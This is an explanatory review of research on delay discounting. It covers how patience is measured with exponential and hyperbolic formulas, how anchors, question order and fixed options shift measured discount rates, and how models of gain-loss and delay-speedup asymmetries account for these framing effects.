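# How framing, order, vivid imagery and psychological distance change choices between sooner and later rewards

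## Choosing between sooner and later rewards, and how patience is measured

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year, and many would choose $100 today over much more next year. Economists study the same behaviour under the names intertemporal choice and time preference. Discounting affects saving, schooling, diet, smoking and any other decision whose costs and benefits come at different times. A person's patience changes with factors other than the rewards and their dates, such as the wording of the question, which option comes to mind first, a picture seen beforehand, or how remote the future feels.

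Economists suspected that imagination affects patience long before experiments tested the idea. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), begins with the Scottish economist John Rae, who argued in 1834 that the actual presence of a desired object fixes attention on it and gives a lively idea of the enjoyment to come. In 1889 the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added that people form only an incomplete picture of their future wants. Then in 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a model that combined all such motives into a single number, the discount rate. Samuelson called the model's central assumption "completely arbitrary", but economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. Frederick and colleagues collected the published estimates of the discount rate, which ranged from minus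 6% a year to infinity and had not converged over time.

### The indifference point and two formulas

In the standard choice, a person picks between a smaller-sooner option, such as $100 now, and a larger-later option, such as $150 in a year. A researcher learns little from a single answer, because someone who takes the $100 might have waited for $151 or might have turned down $1,000. Researchers therefore look for the indifference point, the pair of amounts at which the person finds the two options equally good.

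A formula turns that point into a discount rate. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, give the two in commonest use. The exponential formula is

V = A·e^(-kD)

and the hyperbolic formula is

V = A/(1 + kD)

In both formulas, V is the present value, A the later amount, D the delay (here in years) and k the discount rate. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A higher k means less patience.

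Suppose a person is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year. The exponential formula gives 100 = 150·e^(-k), so k is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. The hyperbolic formula gives 100 = 150/(1 + k), so k is 0.50. The same choice gives two different discount rates, so a published k is hard to interpret without its formula and unit of time.

The two formulas agree at a delay of one year by construction. If the $150 is delayed to five years, its present value is $19.75 on the exponential formula and $42.86 on the hyperbolic one. Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion every year, whereas hyperbolic discounting takes off a proportion that starts large and shrinks over time. If both options are delayed by five years, the choice is between $100 in five years and $150 in six. The exponential discounter is still indifferent, but the hyperbolic discounter values the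 two at $28.57 and $37.50 and so prefers to wait. That preference fades as the sooner payment approaches. People do show this pattern. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

The hyperbolic formula usually fits people's answers better. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues describe, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But the rates may instead fall because people are more patient per month over longer intervals, whenever those intervals start. The psychologist Daniel Read found roughly equal discount rates over three successive eight-month intervals, but a lower rate when people judged the whole 24 months at once.

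People also discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. These choices imply continuously compounded annual discount rates of 139% and 29%.

### Matching, choice lists and payment

Researchers have two main ways of finding an indifference point. In matching, they ask for it directly, for example by asking what amount in one year would be as good as $10 now. In a choice list, they offer a series of choices in which one amount changes step by step. The two amounts may be equal at the top of the list, where nearly everyone takes the money now. As the later amount rises, more patient people switch to it earlier in the list. Hardisty and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $10 now to $11 in a year,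 but prefers $12 in a year to $10 now. The indifference point lies between $11 and $12, so the researcher takes the midpoint, $11.50, and uses the exponential formula to convert it to a rate of 14%.

Matching produces an exact figure from one question, but people find the question hard. They tend to answer in round multiples of the starting amount or use a rule of thumb, such as $100 times the number of years, and such answers probably reveal little about patience. Choosing is easier, but the researcher must decide which amounts to show. The two methods tend to produce different discount rates from the same kinds of people.

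Economists generally insist on paying participants for real. They usually pick one of a participant's choices at random and pay it on the date it names, so that any choice might count. Psychologists more readily accept imagined rewards, which allow them to study large sums, losses and delays of decades. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) explains that when rewards are real, the later payment has to be as certain and as convenient as the sooner one. If the experimenter hands over cash today but promises a transfer in March, participants who take the cash because they distrust the promise will seem impatient.

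Whether the money is real or imagined seems to make little difference to people's choices. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, found little sign of a systematic difference, although several of the studies they reviewed had only 20 to 40 participants per experiment. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, ran a laboratory experiment in Spain and a larger field experiment in Nigeria and got mostly the same answers with real and imagined money. The exception was when only one participant in ten was paid, a common way to save money, which they do not consider a good substitute for paying everyone. Framing experiments that use imagined money are therefore worth considering, at least for ordinary sums.

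### Is there a right amount of patience?

For money, economists often take the market interest rate as the rational benchmark, because people can borrow and lend. Suppose someone choosing between $100 now and $150 in a year needs cash today and can borrow at 10%. They should still choose the $150, because they can borrow $100 to spend now, repay $110 when the $150 arrives, and keep $40. Similarly, taking $100 now over $200 in ten years is sensible for anyone who can invest at more than about 7.2% a year, because the $100 would grow to more than $200. The option worth more at the market rate is therefore the better choice no matter when the person wants to spend the money.

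Most people's answers imply rates far above that. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of laboratory and field experiments, reports an average of 0.33 a year after correcting for the tendency of unintuitive results to go unpublished. People also show high rates when choosing between large sums outside the laboratory. During a reduction in the US armed forces, more than 60,000 departing personnel could choose between a lump sum and yearly payments. The interest rate was 7% at the time, and the yearly payments were worth more to anyone with a discount rate below about 17.5%. Over 90% of the enlisted personnel and more than half of the officers took the lump sum. Cohen and colleagues point out that the yearly payments came with a continuing tie to the reserves, and some people may have taken the lump sum to avoid it.

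If people followed the benchmark, their choices about money would reveal the interest rates they face and almost nothing about how they value experiences over time. Even people who ignore it do not consume a payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, under the standard economic model of lifetime spending, a $100 windfall at age 20 should raise daily spending by about a penny. They also cite an experiment in which participants chose between a cheque immediately and a larger one after two weeks. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque left it uncashed for over two weeks.

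Present bias, the extra pull of a reward that is available immediately, appears to be stronger for goods and chores that people consume or carry out at a set time than for money. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies of this bias. It expresses the bias as a factor that multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate, on top of ordinary discounting, so 1 means no bias and lower values mean stronger bias. The estimate is 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. A manipulation that doesn't change choices about money might therefore still change choices about food, and vice versa.

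Doubt, inflation and the expectation of being richer later also affect the measured discount rate. Doubt alone can have a large effect. In a Dutch study, 82% of one group preferred 100 florins now to 110 florins in a month. When another group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins now and a 50% chance of 110 florins in a month, only 39% took the sooner option.

### Why wording should not matter

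Framing experiments avoid most of these problems. Whether a person's k should be 0.05 or 0.50, it should stay the same when the same options are described in different words. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice "invariance". Two years earlier, in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) had treated it as a criterion of rational choice and described how people violate it. For someone reading on 5 December, a payment "in 26 weeks" and a payment "on 5 June" are the same payment, so a person who would wait for one but not the other can't point to any difference in what they would receive.

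The magnitude effect is a different sort of puzzle, because $15 and $3,000 are different outcomes and a person may care about the difference. Frederick and colleagues doubt that the effect is a mistake. They cite evidence that the gap between the discount rates for small and large amounts widens when the same person judges both in close succession, which would be surprising if people thought the two rates should be equal. It is harder to defend a change in choices this way when only the wording differs. Even then, the two descriptions in an experiment may not have been equivalent to the people who read them. If one wording makes the later payment sound less certain, avoiding that payment is reasonable.

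### Reading the experiments

In a between-person design, the experimenter randomly assigns each person to one of two wordings and compares the groups. Wealth, distrust and expected inflation should then be about the same in both groups, so they cannot easily explain a difference in patience. In a within-person design, each participant answers both versions of the question. This needs fewer people, because each serves as their own comparison, but the first answer can influence the second, and a participant who notices that the two questions are equivalent may make their answers match.

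Results can depend on the study design. In a 1988 study, the economist George Loewenstein asked one group of students what they would pay for a $100 restaurant certificate they could use at once, and another group what they would pay for one they could use only after six months. The two groups gave about the same value, so delay hardly mattered when participants had no second date to compare. Some researchers combine between-person and within-person designs. Hardisty and colleagues had half their participants do matching first and choices second, and the other half do the reverse, so that they could compare first answers between people and both answers within each person.

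Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly. The psychologist Shane Frederick suspected them in questions that offer a choice between saving some lives now and more lives later. Offering the choice, he argued, implies that future lives ought to count for less, "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". Participants are more likely to guess what is expected when the manipulation is obvious. Someone who has just spent five minutes picturing a happy future and is then asked about waiting for money may well guess the point. A good control group does an equally absorbing task that doesn't hint at the expected answer.

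Studies report patience in all sorts of units, including k, dollars and the number of patient choices. To compare them, researchers use a standardised effect size, most often d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals in a group differ. If the average k is 0.50 in the control group and 0.40 in the treated group, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each, then d is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. If the distributions are bell-shaped, about 66% of the treated group would be more patient than the control average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A trivial difference can still be statistically significant if the sample is very large. Some within-person studies divide by the standard deviation of each person's change instead, which can produce a much larger d from the same shift in patience.

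### The kinds of study

Measurement experiments keep the task the same and vary the numbers or the order of the questions, which shows how much of a person's apparent patience comes from the questionnaire. Rewording experiments describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss, or as a delay or a speedup, or give its timing as a date or a length of time. Other researchers record what people think about and look at while they choose, to find out why a wording changes their choices.

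Priming experiments present a picture, word or task before the choice, and for these, attempts at replication matter as much as the original findings. Experiments on temptation change participants' appetite or arousal. In studies of episodic future thinking, participants imagine a particular event in their own future. Experiments on psychological distance make the later date feel nearer or further away. Cross-country surveys and research reviews test whether a result holds outside the place where it was first found, and field trials test the same ideas with people making decisions about their own savings and health.

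## Measurement experiments on anchors and question order

An anchor is a number that people see before making a judgement and that shifts their judgement towards it. A choice list contains many possible anchors, because the researcher has to decide which amounts to include, where to start and whether the amounts rise or fall. These decisions don't change what a participant would get from any one choice, so someone with a settled discount rate should switch at the same amount on every list that includes that amount.

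In *Anchoring effects in experimental discount rate elicitation*, Hermann and Musshoff (2016) gave 146 participants two choice lists, one with a lower range of later payments and one with a wider range. They randomly assigned which list came first and whether the choices were for real money, with 37 unpaid and 36 paid participants in each order. Participants who began with the lower range gave lower discount rates than those who began with the wider one. Payment did not change this anchoring effect, so carelessness with imaginary money is an unlikely cause, although groups this small would reveal only a large difference between paid and unpaid choices.

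Such results fit the theory of constructed preference, which holds that people work out what they want when asked, instead of looking up an answer they already had. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described one form of this as "coherent arbitrariness". On their account, a person's first answer depends heavily on whatever number they happen to have seen, but later answers are consistent with the first. For example, someone might ask for $150 in a year instead of $100 now after seeing one list, but $200 after seeing another. Either way, they will ask for more if the wait is two years. A researcher who saw only one set of answers would think this person had firm preferences.

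### Three ways of asking

Hardisty and colleagues tested how much the way a question is asked affects the answer. In their Study 1, 516 people from an online panel imagined that their city had a budget surplus and could either pay each citizen $300 now or invest the money and pay a different amount in one, ten or 50 years. Half the participants considered losses instead of gains. One group answered by matching. A second used an ordinary choice list, with the later amounts in ascending order for half the group and descending order for the rest. A third used a "staircase", in which a computer uses the previous answers to pick each new amount and closes in on the indifference point. The groups then switched methods, so that everyone did matching either first or second.

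In Study 1, 200 people failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, which left 316. In Study 2, 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, answered simpler questions, and 276 of them were kept. The table shows the median discount rate from each method, calculated using the hyperbolic formula with the delay in years. For Study 1, it covers only the method each person used first.

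| Method | Study 1, gains | Study 1, losses | Study 2, gains | Study 2, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| Choice list | 1.59 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Staircase | 2.55 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

A rate of 0.75 means that $300 now is worth as much as $525 in a year, and a rate of 1.59 means that it is worth as much as $777. Hardisty and colleagues attribute the difference in Study 1 to the amounts on offer. Some choices were extreme, such as $300 today or $85,000 in a year, and participants may have concluded that a reasonable person could find them hard to make.

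An earlier study from the same laboratory offered $250 today against only $230 to $410 in a year, and the median rate for gains was 0.28. Because the list of amounts stopped at $410, nobody could show a rate much above 0.64. But if most people's rates had really been as high as 1.59, that limit alone would have left the median near 0.64. The much lower median of 0.28 suggests that the range also changed people's answers, though the two studies had different participants and different delays.

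The matching questions in Study 1 provide better evidence because everyone answered the same ones, and participants were randomly assigned to answer them either before or after a list or staircase. Those who answered them second showed higher discount rates for both gains and losses.

In Study 2 the largest amount on the choice list was $10,000, and the pattern reversed, with matching producing the highest rates. Hardisty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the smaller range. That could explain why the choice-list rate for gains fell by half, but not why the matching rate more than doubled, since people in the matching group saw no list. Study 2 also dropped the story about the city, replaced the 50-year delay with one of six months and drew on a different pool of people. Any of these changes might have affected the rates.

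### Predicting what people do

Matching doesn't show people amounts that could influence their answers, but it predicted their behaviour less well than the choice list or the staircase. At the end of Study 1, participants chose between $100 now and $200 in a year, and two of them received what they chose. The correlation between taking the $100 and the discount rate for gains was 0.68 for the choice list, 0.32 for the staircase and 0.07 for matching. The staircase predicted smoking from discount rates for gains but not losses, the choice list predicted it from those for losses but not gains, and matching predicted it from neither.

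Participants in Study 2 answered questions about 18 everyday behaviours and made a real choice about money. The average correlation with discount rates was about 0.18 for the two choice methods and 0.10 for matching. With discount rates for gains, the correlation with smoking was 0.23 for the choice list and 0.12 for matching. The correlation with paying off credit cards in full was 0.52 for the staircase, 0.25 for the choice list and 0.12 for matching. Matching did better on late fees, with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.10 for the choice list. Most of these relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation between people.

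Hardisty and colleagues suggest that people make fewer errors when choosing between options than when matching, which means writing in a figure themselves, because choosing is easier. They also expect one choice to predict another better than matching does. Study 2 gives this second idea less support, because matching predicted the real choice between $100 and $200 about as well as the other methods did.

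There is also a statistical reason why a method can be open to suggestion and still predict well. If a list raises everyone's discount rate by a similar proportion, people's rank order stays the same, and so does any correlation based on it. Confusion about the question, however, changes that order.

The hyperbolic formula fit matching answers best. For gains in Study 2, it accounted for an average of 98% of the variation in each person's matching answers, compared with 92% for the choice list and 88% for the staircase. This may be partly because matching yields exact figures. The close fit could also reflect coherent arbitrariness, in which a person's answers agree closely with one another but reveal little about how that person behaves.

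### Rising and falling amounts

Robles and Vargas (2008) and Robles, Vargas and Bejarano (2009) presented the same amounts in different orders. Participants chose between $1,000 after a delay and an immediate sum from $1 to $1,000. They were more patient when the immediate sums started at $1,000 and fell than when they started at $1 and rose. In the 2009 study, the median discount rate was 0.0004 for the falling list and 0.002 for the rising one. If these are daily rates in the hyperbolic formula, $1,000 in a year would be worth about $873 today on the falling list and $578 on the rising one.

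Becker (2018), in *Sequencing Effects and Loss Aversion in a Delay Discounting Task*, calculated a d of 0.57 from the 2009 results and repeated the task with students in Arizona. Each student worked through both a rising and a falling list of 30 immediate amounts at eight delays, from six hours to 25 years. Becker plotted the present value of the $1,000 against the delay and used the area under the curve to measure patience. The area runs from 0 to 1, and a larger area means more patience. Among the 61 students in the analysis, the average area was 0.626 on the falling lists and 0.446 on the rising ones, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62) close to the one from 2009.

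The effect doesn't always appear. Robles-Sotelo and Vargas (2007), in *Functional parameters of delay discounting assessment tasks*, had earlier shown each person the amounts in only one direction and found similar patience in the two groups. People discounted more when the same amounts came in random order. Comparing groups may miss a difference that appears when each person does both lists, or the effect may come from people reacting to the contrast between the lists.

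Careless answers could also produce the pattern, because Becker's task moved on to the next delay as soon as a person switched. A stray click on a rising list would record a low value for the delayed $1,000 and make the person seem impatient, while one on a falling list would make them seem patient. Li (2018) notes in *The Effect of Risk Aversion, Loss Aversion and Impulsivity on Delay Discounting* that Robles and Vargas found no significant difference between this short version and one that continues to the end of the list, which is some evidence against this explanation.

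Hardisty and colleagues varied the order of the later amounts instead. For gains, people who started with the largest amounts were somewhat more patient, but with only 38 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. For losses, the effect was clear among the 43 participants and went in the opposite direction. Those who started with the largest losses had higher discount rates, meaning a stronger wish to postpone the losses.

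### Fixed options and fixed attributes

Most choice lists keep one option the same in every row. Suppose a woman answers two lists about a six-month wait. The first fixes $100 now and raises the later amount, and she switches to waiting when it reaches $118. So $118 in six months seems to be worth $100 to her today. The second list fixes $118 in six months and raises the immediate amount. She should switch to taking the money now at $100, but she doesn't until it reaches $112. The hyperbolic formula gives her a discount rate of 0.36 a year on the first list and about 0.11 on the second.

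On both lists, she wants something extra before she will give up the option that stays the same. This makes sense if the fixed option has become her reference point, the outcome against which she measures gains and losses. Giving up a fixed $100 today then feels like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

The figures in this invented example follow the medians in a real experiment. Li and Zhong (2022), in *Reference dependence in intertemporal preferences*, gave 21 choice lists to 101 students in Singapore and analysed the 83 who never switched more than once on a list. The median student valued $1 in six months at 85 cents today when the immediate payment was fixed, and at 95 cents when the later payment was fixed. Three-quarters of the students gave a higher value in the second case, and a fifth gave a lower one.

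Li and Zhong's lists were more complicated than the example, since most of the changing options paid something on both dates. The gap also narrowed, to 91 cents versus 95 cents, when they used a model that allowed for errors and for each extra dollar mattering less than the one before. Even so, they estimate that researchers who fix the immediate payment and ignore the reference point will report an annual discount rate of 29.4%, when 22.6% would be more accurate.

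In *Side Effects in Time Discounting Procedures*, Sawicki and Białek (2016) studied 283 people and found that keeping one option fixed, without telling participants to treat it as normal, shifted choices as much as a scenario that explicitly set a reference point.

A researcher can also fix one attribute of both options, either the amounts or the delays. *Fixed Attributes and Discounting Behavior* (Cao, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in an online experiment, analysing answers from 192 people. One set of 24 choices fixed the amounts at $25 and $30 and varied the delays. The other set fixed the delays at 5 and 90 days and varied the amounts. The median daily discount rate was 0.025 when the delays varied, which makes $30 in 90 days worth about $9 today. It was 0.014 when the amounts varied, which makes the same $30 worth about $13. The gap was larger in a second experiment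 with 143 people, where the rates were 0.10 when the delays varied and 0.033 when the amounts varied.

The two sets contained different choices, so the gap might have come from the formula. Cao and colleagues therefore also looked for direct contradictions between the sets. For example, a person might take $25 in 6 days over $30 in 88 days, yet turn down $26 in 5 days for $29 in 90 days, even though the sooner option is now better and the later one worse. Contradictions that implied more patience when the amounts changed appeared in 14.2% of the question pairs where they were possible, compared with 3.8% for the opposite kind. Only about a fifth of the participants had any such pairs, but their answers were consistent with the main result.

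Cao and colleagues think that people attend more to whatever changes from one question to the next, so the larger payment stands out when the amounts change and the wait stands out when the delays change. Response times offer some support, because the effect was larger in people who were especially quick to pick the option that was better on the changing attribute. But the effect was no larger when people had to remember a string of five letters while choosing. Cao and colleagues had expected the memory task to strengthen the effect by leaving less attention for the attribute that stayed the same.

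### Rival explanations

People may settle on a level of patience in the first question or two and carry it forward, which would explain the effects of range and order. Query theory, which links preferences to the order in which reasons come to mind, also gives early questions a special role. The carry-forward explanation fits Hermann and Musshoff's results and the matching answers that followed a list in Hardisty and colleagues' Study 1, but it fits Becker's results less well. Students who began with a rising list should have stayed impatient on the falling one, but Becker found no sign that the order of the lists mattered.

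Robles and colleagues suggested the magnitude effect as an explanation, since a falling list starts with large sums. It could also explain the order effects in Hardisty and colleagues' Study 1, because Hardisty had found in other work that people are keener to postpone large losses than small ones. For gains, anchoring leads to a different prediction, that someone who has just seen $85,000 should hold out for more money later and so seem less patient. With more participants, the order of the gains could have separated the two explanations. The range experiments count against the magnitude effect, though, since larger later amounts went with less patience.

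Becker tested whether falling amounts feel like a series of losses. If they do, people who are more averse to losses should show a larger order effect. Becker measured loss aversion by asking each student to accept or reject 225 gambles, and found it unrelated to the size of the order effect. The data were about 350 times more likely if there was no relationship than under the alternative Becker specified. But Li, working with the same supervisor in the same year, concluded that loss aversion, risk aversion and impulsivity help explain the effect. Both works are master's theses, and the disagreement is unresolved.

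Participants may also treat the amounts as information, assuming the researcher had good reasons for choosing them. This would explain the effects of range, including the effect of a list on later matching answers. It explains order effects less well. Someone who sees the amounts one at a time and stops after switching between the sooner and later reward sees only one end of the range, so order could affect what seems reasonable. But Hardisty and colleagues showed the whole list on one page, so everyone had the same information, and order still affected answers about losses.

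Participants in Hermann and Musshoff's experiment may have treated the range of amounts as advice, even though their choices were paid. Real money might discourage people from giving an answer just to please the experimenter, but it gives them no reason to abandon an answer they think is sensible. A better test would be to tell participants that a computer picked the amounts at random. If people had been treating the range as advice, it should then matter much less.

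Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue in *Complexity and Time* (2024) that people find delayed payments hard to value and fall back on rough answers that respond too little to the length of the delay. They gave 500 people ordinary choices about delayed money along with "atemporal mirrors", which involve similar arithmetic but no waiting. For example, participants had to value $50 that "shrinks" by 4% twelve times and is then paid at once. The right answer is $30.64, however patient the participant is.

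People made much the same errors with the mirrors as they seem to make with delays. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. The correlation between people's answers in the two tasks was 0.34. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people to estimate the chance that they had failed to make the best choice. Confident people discounted almost exponentially, and the hyperbolic pattern came mainly from those who had doubts.

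This uncertainty could explain why anchors work, since people who don't know what $50 in a year is worth to them have more reason to rely on the numbers they see. On Enke and colleagues' lists, the immediate amount falls from the full later payment to $2. Someone with no idea what the later payment is worth to them might switch near the middle of the list, at about half that payment, whether the delay is a week or seven years. That person would look extremely impatient over the week and fairly patient over the seven years.

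If uncertainty is the cause, anchors should most affect people who report the least confidence. Changing the range of a list should also shift people's answers about shrinking payments, where no time preference is involved. The main experiments in *Complexity and Time* don't test either prediction, because they vary the delay and the difficulty of the description, not the order of the amounts or the range of the list.

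## Experiments that reword a choice as a gain, a loss, a delay or a speedup

Thaler's 1981 study also compared prizes with fines. Some respondents imagined winning $15 and said how much they would want instead if they had to wait. Besides the $60 after a year, Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives median answers of $30 after three months and $100 after three years, which imply annual discount rates of 277% and 63%. Others imagined getting a traffic ticket and said how much they would pay if they could put off the payment.

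Heilman, Kusev and colleagues (2021) report in *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* that Thaler's rates for gains were three to ten times his rates for losses, such as fines. At a third of the 139% rate implied by the $60, someone would pay about $24 a year later to put off a $15 fine, and at a tenth of it, about $17.

This difference is the gain-loss asymmetry, or sign effect. It resembles a gap between the interest rates at which a person will lend and borrow. Someone who gives up $100 today for $150 in a year is in effect lending at 50%, and someone who puts off a $100 bill and pays $150 in a year is borrowing at 50%. Scholten and Read (2013), in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, note that a person who finds receiving $100 today as good as receiving $150 in a year will typically prefer to pay the $100 bill today. A shortage of cash can't easily explain this,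 because people short of cash should want both to get money early and to pay bills late.

The asymmetry between gains and losses doesn't by itself break the rule that wording should not matter, since winning $100 and owing $100 are different outcomes. Prizes and fines also differ in other ways, because a prize is a windfall and a fine is a debt to an authority that some people may simply want to be rid of. Comparing $100 won in a lottery with $100 of overdue wages would show how much it matters whether money is won or owed, because both are gains.

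### Moving a reward from its expected date

A stricter test keeps the outcomes the same and changes only the date people expect them. Loewenstein (1988), in *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice*, reported three experiments of this kind. The first measured preferences between immediate and delayed consumption using three methods that described the same final outcomes differently, and the preferences differed by method. The other two experiments repeated and extended this result, and the last used real choices.

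In the best-known example, described by Frederick and colleagues, people who expected to get a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it at once, whereas people who expected it at once wanted an average of $126 to wait a year. Both groups were pricing the same one-year difference, but the second group's price was more than twice the first's, a pattern called the delay-speedup asymmetry. Researchers have since tested this asymmetry and the gain-loss asymmetry in 61 countries.

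Part of the gap may have little to do with time. People often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and here one group was selling a year's use of the recorder while the other was buying it. The two questions also leave people with slightly different amounts of money.

Scholten and Read's examples avoid that second problem. In one, a person entitled to $100 today can take it as planned or wait a year for $200. In the other, a person entitled to $200 in a year can wait as planned or take $100 today. Both people choose between the same two payments. Yet someone who is indifferent in the first case will typically keep the $200 in the second, refusing to give up the same 100% interest to be paid sooner.

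### Counting from what was expected

Loewenstein and Prelec (1992), in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, proposed a model that accounts for both asymmetries. They took reference points and the extra weight on losses from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk. The reference point is usually what people already have, so $100 counts as a gain of $100. But for someone who has been promised $100 today, receiving it is no gain and not receiving it is a loss of $100. In the model, people then multiply the value of anything delayed by a discount factor, the fraction of its value that remains after the delay.

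Suppose a year's wait leaves 0.8 of an outcome's value, value is proportional to money, and losses count 1.2 times as much as gains. Someone who has not been promised money on either date values $100 now the same as $125 in a year, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. Someone promised $100 today loses 1.2 × 100 = 120 units of value by giving it up, and needs $150 in a year to make up for that, because 0.8 × 150 = 120. Someone promised $125 in a year loses 1.2 × 0.8 × 125 = 120 units by giving it up, and needs $120 today.

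The pattern reverses for payments. A person who owes $100 today gains 100 units by not paying it. The later payment is a loss, so each dollar of it counts as 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 units, and this person will agree to pay at most about $104 in a year. Someone who owes $125 in a year gains 0.8 × 125 = 100 units by escaping that payment. Each dollar paid today counts as 1.2 units, so this person will pay at most about $83 now. The table shows the resulting annual interest rates, all for one person with the same discount factor.

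| Expected date | Receipt | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Today, with the option to delay | 50% | 4% |
| In a year, with the option to speed up | 4% | 50% |

Benzion and colleagues in 1989 and Shelley in 1993 found this reversal. According to Frederick and colleagues, people in these studies asked for more money to bring a payment forward than they would pay to postpone it. The discount rate reverses, but in all four cases people tend to prefer the date they had expected. This looks like impatience when they expect to receive money today, but like patience when they expect to pay today, because they settle the smaller bill at once.

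The model makes implausible predictions when loss aversion is stronger. If losses counted twice as much as gains, the person promised $125 in a year would refuse anything below $200 today, yet few people would turn down $150 now to get $125 in a year. In this example, any weight above 1.25 means the person would demand more money today than they were due in a year. *Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon, 2013) cites one estimate of this weight for choices over time that is close to 2 and others that range from 1.15 to 1.44.

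### Why the loss curve has to be more elastic

In this model, loss aversion explains the delay-speedup asymmetry but not the gain-loss asymmetry. When someone with no expected payment date chooses between paying $100 now and paying more later, both options are losses, so the extra weight on losses multiplies both sides and cancels out.

Loewenstein and Prelec therefore made a further assumption about the shape of the value curve, which concerns its elasticity. Elasticity is the percentage by which value changes when the amount changes by 1%. They assumed that it is greater for losses than for gains. A simple curve of this type is x^a, where x is the amount and a is the elasticity. If a year's wait leaves 0.8 of an outcome's value, the later amount Y that matches $100 now satisfies

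100^a = 0.8 × Y^a

which gives

Y = 100 × (1/0.8)^(1/a)

Y is about $145 for gains, with a = 0.6, and about $128 for losses, with a = 0.9. In both cases the later outcome must carry 25% more value to offset the wait. The value of a gain rises more slowly with the amount than the value of a loss does, so adding 25% more value takes 45% more money for a gain and 28% more for a loss. A researcher who assumed that value is proportional to money would report interest rates of 45% and 28% and conclude that this person is more patient about losses, although the discount factor is 0.8 for both.

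The result doesn't depend on this particular curve. *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2005) states a theorem that, in a model with one discount function for gains and losses, the gain-loss asymmetry implies that value is more elastic for losses. However, the curve x^a has the same elasticity at every amount, so it can't produce the magnitude effect. To produce that effect too, Loewenstein and Prelec assumed that elasticity rises with the size of the amount.

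Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether the shape of the value curve is enough. They measured the value curve and the discount function separately, first with imaginary money and 65 students in Rotterdam, then in a second experiment that introduced real payments. As the model assumes, the value curve had different shapes for gains and losses, and the students were loss averse. But the discount function also differed between gains and losses, which the model doesn't allow.

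The students' raw answers show a similar pattern. The median student treated €200 in a year as equivalent to €181 today, whether the money was a gain or a loss. At five years, the median equivalent of €500 was €296.50 today for a gain and €390.50 for a loss. The implied annual rate for gains is about 10% at both delays, while the rate for losses falls from about 10% to 5%. A fixed difference in elasticity should already have shown up at one year. The gain-loss asymmetry may therefore depend on the length of the delay, and a study that uses only a one-year delay could miss it.

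### Losing money or losing time

Scholten and Read explained the delay-speedup asymmetry differently. In Loewenstein and Prelec's model, a person judges how much each option is worth and picks the one worth more. *The Unified Tradeoff Model* (2024) calls such models "alternative-based" and contrasts them with "attribute-based" models, in which people compare the options directly on each feature. In Scholten and Read's tradeoff model, which is attribute-based, a person weighs the difference in time against the difference in money and is indifferent when the two balance.

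Loss aversion produces the gain-loss asymmetry directly in this model. Suppose a year's wait counts for 50 units and each dollar gained counts for one. Then receiving $100 now is as good as receiving $150 in a year. If each dollar lost counts for two, an extra $25 on a bill counts for 50 units, so paying $100 now is as bad as paying $125 in a year. The extra weight on losses doesn't cancel, because it applies to the difference between the amounts and not to the time.

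Scholten and Read built two versions of the model to explain the delay-speedup asymmetry. In the outcome-framing version, as in the older account, people react to not receiving money, or not having to pay a bill, on the expected date. In the time-framing version, they react to the change in timing itself. Receiving money later or paying a bill sooner counts as a loss of time, while receiving money sooner or paying a bill later counts as a gain. People are more sensitive to the losses of time than to the gains.

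For example, a year might be worth $25 to someone in an ordinary choice, $30 when they lose it and $20 when they gain it. If promised $100 today, they would want $130 to wait a year, and if promised $125 in a year, they would accept $105 today. In this version, nobody turns down a larger, earlier reward as long as a gained year is worth something, however much more a lost year counts.

Scholten and Read compared the two versions on matching and choice data, and time framing consistently predicted the answers better. The tradeoff model also explains a 2006 finding by Malkoc and Zauberman. Discount rates fell more steeply as the wait grew longer when people were delaying a receipt than when they were speeding one up, so the rates in the two frames were more alike at longer delays. In the tradeoff model, each further month of waiting adds less weight than the one before, so a change of date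 matters less when the delay is already long.

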